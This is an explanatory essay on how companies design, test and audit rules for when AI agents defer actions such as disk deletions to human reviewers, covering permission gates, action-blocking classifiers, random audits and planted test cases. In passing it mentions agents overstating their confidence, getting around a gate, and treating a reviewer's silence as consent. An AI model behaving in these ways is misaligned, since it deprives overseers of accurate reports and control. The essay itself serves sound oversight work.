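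The argument for letting the agent judge when to escalate is that a gate can assess only what reaches it. If an agent guesses what a "quick" pit stop is, its database queries are all harmless, so a permission check would not stop it. Gaps in a request often appear only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61 percent of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11 percent when it had just the task description. A gate that read the request in advance would probably miss most of them too. When Claude Code stops, its most common reason is to offer a choice between approaches, which a permission rule would rarely make it do.

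The two work best together if the agent can ask for more reviews than the gate requires but can't skip any. The meta-controller can treat a question from the agent as evidence that p is low, then weigh the question against the other requests in the queue. Preventing the agent from skipping reviews also makes misreporting less harmful, since an agent that overstates its confidence still can't cancel a review the gate requires.

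The agent also has to explain what it has done so far. Chen and colleagues had a language model judge more than 3,000 of their agents' escalation messages, and it rated 74 percent as giving a person enough information to act. Nearly all the messages described the fault and the help needed, but 36 percent left out part of what the agent had already done or checked. The monitor could fill in the error messages and failed commands from its own records, so a message form should ask the agent for the rest: which changes it has saved, what is unfinished and what it has tested.

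## Testing a deferral rule before and during use

A company's deferral rule can lose money even if it combines an outside gate with an agent that asks for extra reviews. The usual first test uses past cases with known answers. For each possible confidence threshold, the company records the coverage, which is the share of cases the agent would handle alone, and the risk, which is the error rate among those cases. Plotting risk against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve.

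*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports error rates at different confidence cutoffs for a language model that got 7.3 percent of 1,218 test prompts wrong. Of the 975 answers in the most confident 80 percent, 25 (2.6 percent) were wrong. The most confident 35 percent contained no mistakes. If confidence had been unrelated to accuracy, the error rate would have stayed near 7.3 percent at every cutoff.

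Those 25 mistakes are 2.6 percent of the accepted answers but 2.1 percent of all the prompts. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that researchers should use the share of all prompts when they average over the whole curve. If they use the share of accepted answers, one mistake among the ten most confident answers counts as a 10 percent error rate at that point, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. Switching to the share of all prompts changed the ranking of confidence methods on five of six datasets.

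### Counting the whole cost

Neither version of the curve shows what happens to the cases the agent hands over. The error rate among autonomous actions usually falls as the agent hands over more, so asking more often looks better. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), on content moderation, counts the reviewer's time against handing cases over but assumes she catches every mistake that reaches her.

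Assuming a perfect reviewer can change which deferral rule looks best. When Turan scored his 125 coding actions, he penalized allowing an action that should never run 50 times as heavily as a false alarm. Handing over almost everything gave the lowest total penalty with a perfect reviewer, but fewer requests worked better when he simulated a reviewer who tires.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the company's servers again produce 12 deletions an hour and the agents get 5 percent of them wrong, but the agents' confidence now helps identify the wrong ones. The engineer catches 80 percent of the harmful deletions she sees, and a review takes her five minutes on average. Waiting costs $4 a minute.

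| Requests an hour | Share automated | Error rate when automated | Hourly loss if the supervisor were perfect, instant and free | Actual hourly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.0% | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| 2 | 83% | 3.0% | $600 | $808 |
| 4 | 67% | 2.0% | $320 | $696 |
| 6 | 50% | 1.3% | $160 | $728 |
| 8 | 33% | 0.8% | $60 | $928 |
| 10 | 17% | 0.5% | $20 | $1,656 |

The last column adds the cost of the mistakes the engineer misses, $20 for each review and the cost of waiting. The total is lowest at four requests an hour. At ten an hour, the agents' own error rate is very low, but the company loses more than it would if the agents never asked for review. A test should therefore measure the actual total cost at the load the company expects.

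*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) accounts for the cost of a review and the reviewer's mistakes. But it assumes that handing over one case doesn't change the cost of another, so it doesn't cover review queues or reviewers getting tired.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, test the agent and its reviewers as one system:

system's success rate = share automated × agent's success rate on those cases + share handed over × reviewers' success rate

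One test used 750 questions about patients' medical records. Working alone, GPT-5.4 got 72.8 percent right and Sonnet 5 got 72.5 percent. To show that the whole system would reach 76 percent accuracy, GPT-5.4 had to hand 39.2 percent of cases to a human, and Sonnet 5 had to hand over 29.6 percent. Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can therefore need very different amounts of human time.

The researchers chose each threshold on half the cases, with a margin of five percentage points, then tested it unchanged on the other half. This guards against a threshold that happens to suit the cases used to choose it. But they assumed that reviewers would be right 90 percent of the time, and under that assumption no threshold could raise the system's success rate above 90 percent.

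### What an interruption rate leaves out

Companies often publish how rarely their agents interrupt people. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a classifier that checks the riskier actions of coding agents in Cursor, a code editor. It blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews, and about 7 percent of chats have at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak say some business customers previously had roughly 40 percent of actions blocked.

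These percentages have different denominators. A chat may contain many actions, and most actions never reach the classifier because a list of permitted commands or a sandbox covers them. More importantly, Gomes and McPeak don't report how many harmful actions the classifier allows. Suppose 50 of 1,000 chats contain a harmful action. A classifier that interrupts those 50 and 20 safe chats would have the same 7 percent interruption rate as one that interrupts 70 safe chats and misses all 50 harmful ones.

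To test the classifier that allows or blocks its agent's actions, Cursor labelled 6,122 actions, mostly from about 12 hours of its developers' work, and added invented dangerous cases. It also ran the same case several times, because a classifier that allows an action six times and blocks it four times probably has unclear instructions. Cursor removed duplicates of common actions, so an error rate measured on this set wouldn't be the error rate in daily use.

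### Missing outcomes

Once the rule is in use, the company sees only some of the outcomes it needs to judge the rule. If the engineer refuses a deletion, nobody finds out whether it would have broken the backup. If the agent acts alone, the result may go unchecked until someone needs that backup.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of a court that learns whether a defendant would miss trial only if a judge releases him. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, where only patients whom doctors choose to test get a definite diagnosis.

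Records that leave out rejected actions can make an unsafe agent look safe. Suppose the agent proposes 100 deletions, of which 95 are correct and five are harmful. The engineer catches four of the five harmful ones and approves the rest. The company's records then show 96 deletions, 99 percent of which succeeded. That is above the 98 percent threshold, so the company might stop the reviews, and the failure rate would rise from 1 to 5 percent.

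Statistical corrections can't fully repair such records if the engineer used information that isn't in them. For example, she may have refused a deletion because a colleague told her about a planned change to the backups. In this situation, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) calculates a range of possible values for some measures of loss instead of a single figure.

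### Recording what the agent would have done

An easy remedy is to save the agent's proposal before the engineer answers. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) shows that the benefit of handing over is then the human's accuracy minus the model's on the same handed-over cases. In a hate-speech dataset, people were about 30 percentage points more accurate than the model on the tenth of posts it handed over. Overall accuracy rose by only about three points, which understates how useful those reviews were. On photographs of galaxies, handing over brought no clear improvement, and the estimated benefit was negative when people took more than about 30 percent of the cases.

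If the company has no record of the proposals, it can compare cases just above the threshold with cases just below it. These cases should be similar apart from who decided them, so a jump in accuracy at the threshold estimates the difference in accuracy between human and model. Palomba and colleagues found that most such estimates on real datasets were too uncertain to be useful. The difference would be even harder to estimate in the disk example, where an engineer who answers immediately should be one percentage point more accurate than the agent at the threshold. A company would need about 2,300 cases on each side for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.

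The company still needs a right answer to compare each saved proposal with. If it uses the engineer's decisions, a perfect agent will appear to be wrong 1 percent of the time, because the engineer is wrong that often. When the agent and the engineer disagree, someone should look for better evidence, for example by restoring the backup on a spare server.

The company can also run the agent on live cases without letting it change anything, which engineers call shadow mode. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) recommends this before giving an agent more autonomy, because it reveals missing data, needless requests and corrections that employees have been making unnoticed. Shadow mode works well for a single decision but less well for a longer task, because the agent's second step depends on the result of a first step that was never carried out. For this reason, Chatrath and colleagues reuse saved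 runs only when the agent finishes its work before the decision to hand over. They rerun the task under each rule if a person may step in midway, which on a server would require a realistic copy of the system.

### Random audits

An audit of autonomous actions has to include some that nobody had reason to doubt. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that standard corrections work only if every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. If the company never audits deletions with a reported confidence above 0.99, it cannot calculate their error rate from the deletions it does audit.

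Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, present a simpler version of Kiyani and colleagues' method, with compulsory reviews below a confidence threshold and random spot checks above it. If the spot checks cover 10 percent of those cases, each mistake they find counts as ten, since about nine similar ones went unchecked. The threshold changes only when a reviewer finds a mistake:

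new threshold = old threshold + η(1 − π − α)/π

Here π is the probability that the case would be reviewed, α is the share of mistakes that the company allows to escape review, and η sets the step size. If α is 0.2, a confident mistake found in a spot check raises the threshold by 7η, while a mistake that the rule sent to compulsory review lowers it by 0.2η. It therefore takes 35 mistakes of the second kind to cancel the effect of one of the first.

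Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of mistakes that escape review differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ)/n, where γ is the spot-check share and n is the expected number of mistakes. This limit holds even if the confidence scores are poor. With η = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, it is 30/n, so the company needs 300 mistakes to guarantee that the expected share is within ten percentage points of α. An agent with a 5 percent error rate takes 6,000 deletions to make that many. For rare mistakes, the researchers offer a looser standard that limits unreviewed mistakes as a share of all decisions. Both versions assume that reviewers are always right.

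A company that audits actions afterwards can wait until the engineer is free, so an audit adds little delay. She can also check what happened, which is more reliable than predicting it.

The test sample has to come from the actions that the meta-controller let through. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) describes two models that failed about 25 percent of the time in an audit of general data. In use, one never failed and the other always did, because the process that selected their outputs favoured different cases.

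Using a language model as the auditor would save time, but someone has to measure its error rates too. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that these rates can depend on the runs the model reads, so the company can't assume that rates measured on one agent's runs apply to another's.

### Planted cases

Besides auditing the agent, the company tests the reviewer with planted cases. It occasionally replaces a real request with one known to be harmful, as Anthropic did in its test of permission prompts, and makes sure that approving it has no effect.

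Suppose the engineer catches 40 of 50 planted deletions. Her true detection rate is probably between 66 and 90 percent. If answers take ten minutes and waiting costs $40, a review of the disk deletion is worthwhile when she catches more than 60 percent, so it is worthwhile even at the low end of that range. Planted cases should be rare and look like the agent's real mistakes, since a reviewer who sees many obvious ones will check more carefully than usual or learn to recognise them.

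Fifty planted cases may provide much less information than their number suggests if they resemble one another. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, reports in its full title that its planted-defect result disappeared after a correction for clustered cases.

### How many audits are enough

If the agent's true error rate is r, the chance that n independent audits find no mistakes is (1 − r)ⁿ. To support a claim that the error rate is below r with 95 percent confidence, this chance has to be 5 percent or less:

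n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r)

| Error rate to rule out | Audits without a mistake | Cost at $20 each |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | $2,980 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $59,900 |

By the same calculation, the 427 correct answers at the top of the earlier risk-coverage curve support only a claim that the error rate is below about 0.7 percent. If a company set its cut-off just below these answers because they contained no mistakes, even this figure would be too optimistic, and the company should test the cut-off on new cases.

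The number of audits needed depends on how reliably the auditor notices mistakes. If she notices only 80 percent of them, ruling out a 2 percent error rate takes 186 audits, compared with 149 if she notices them all. The number doesn't depend on how many actions the agents take, as *IMMACULATE* (2026) points out for audits of language-model services.

The audited deletions also have to be independent of one another. If deletions come in groups of ten that are always all correct or all wrong, the audit has to cover 149 groups, or 1,490 deletions. Chatrath and colleagues therefore count repeated runs of one case as a single case, and analyse related cases, such as those from the same patient, as a group.

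A good agent with a true error rate of 1 percent has only a 22 percent chance of passing this test of 149 audits without a mistake. The company could decide in advance to allow one mistake, which raises the number of audits to 236. It can't keep auditing until the agent passes, because repeated checks give a bad agent more chances to pass. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends a confidence sequence, a range for the error rate that stays valid however often the company checks it.

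### Rare and severe mistakes

Even 2,995 audits without an error can't rule out an error rate just under one in 1,000, which is far too high when a mistake could destroy the only copy of the customer records. Collecting enough real cases to rule out a lower rate would take too long, and each failure among them would be a disaster.

Companies can construct dangerous cases for testing, as Cursor did because the worst ones were too rare in normal use. These tests can show that an agent deletes records after misreading a folder's name, but not how often folders with easily misread names occur. They also cover only the dangers that somebody thought of.

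Evidence about the safeguards is often easier to get than evidence about the agent. If the company restores the second copy of the records and checks it, a wrong deletion no longer costs $50 million. The company can also test whether the permission system blocks the deletion, whatever the agent tries. Both checks reduce the harm from a mistake without requiring anyone to estimate a tiny probability.

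### Load tests and sensitivity checks

A test in which the supervisor always answers immediately will miss most of the problems caused by queues and unanswered requests. The company should replay real requests with slower answers, with nobody on duty, and with many requests arriving at once. It can work out the right result for each condition beforehand.

| Simulated condition | Right result in the example |
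|---|---|
| Answers take 30 minutes on average and waiting costs $4 a minute | Agents delete the log files without asking |
| The engineer usually answers in 10 minutes but is absent, and delay costs $0.4t a minute | Agents delete the log files after 15 minutes but keep the customer records |
| Thirty disks fill up at once for the same reason | The engineer receives one combined question |

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) includes a test in which the person who must approve a decision is slow or absent. An agent fails if it treats silence as consent, and passes if it keeps watching, sending alerts or asking. This standard is right for the customer records but not for the disk, because the company has authorised a timed fallback for the disk. The test should therefore check whether the agent takes the default the company set for the action being tested.

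Simulated answers also can't show how well the engineer judges under pressure. To measure that, the company needs a drill with the people who are on call, including planted cases late in a busy shift.

A sensitivity check measures how wrong each estimate would have to be to change the decision. Handing the disk deletion to the supervisor is worth $20, assuming a ten-minute wait and leaving out the delay to other requests. In the table, only one estimate changes at a time.

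| Quantity | Estimate | Acting becomes better |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accuracy (p) | 0.95 | Above 0.96 |
| Supervisor accuracy (h) | 0.99 | Below 0.98 |
| Error cost (L) | $2,000 | Below $1,500 |
| Average response time | 10 minutes | Above 15 minutes |

Small errors in the estimates can reverse this decision, but they don't cost much. If p is actually 0.97, handing over loses only $20. The company should worry more about several estimates being wrong at once. On a bad day, h might fall to 0.97 while answers take 30 minutes, and handing over would then lose $100 per request.

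Chatrath and colleagues similarly calculate the lowest reviewer accuracy at which a system still meets its target. A company can compare that figure with its reviewers' accuracy on planted cases. They also warn that a stricter selection may send reviewers harder cases, so an h measured on ordinary requests may be too high for those that agents hand over.

### When to tighten the rule or suspend autonomy

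The company should write down its limits before it sees the results. GitLab, which sells software-development tools, advises setting a required success rate and the number of cases to measure it on before giving an agent more autonomy. The company should also decide in advance what success rate, over how many cases, would lead it to reduce the agent's autonomy.

If the limit is a 2 percent error rate, four mistakes in the first 50 audits are a good reason to raise the confidence an agent needs to act alone. An agent at the limit would make four or more mistakes in 50 audits less than 2 percent of the time. If the engineer answers late or misses planted cases, the company should reduce her workload instead, because raising the threshold would send her more requests and make both problems worse.

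When agents start sending more requests, someone should check a sample of the new ones. GitLab advises treating the rise as a sign that the system is correctly refusing to go beyond its evidence, but a faulty update could also make agents ask about deletions they used to get right.

Some events justify suspending an agent's autonomy without waiting for statistical evidence. These include the agent getting around the gate, a severe mistake that the safeguards should have prevented, or a change in the backup software that makes earlier audits irrelevant. Chatrath and colleagues recalculate the threshold from saved results if only the costs or the target change, but rerun the tests after a significant change to the agent, its tools or its mix of cases.

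The company needs a plan for suspension, because the work doesn't stop and one engineer can't keep up with all 12 deletions an hour. Where it can, the company should suspend only the affected type of action. It should also have a second engineer or a tested holding action ready for the work the agents can no longer do alone.
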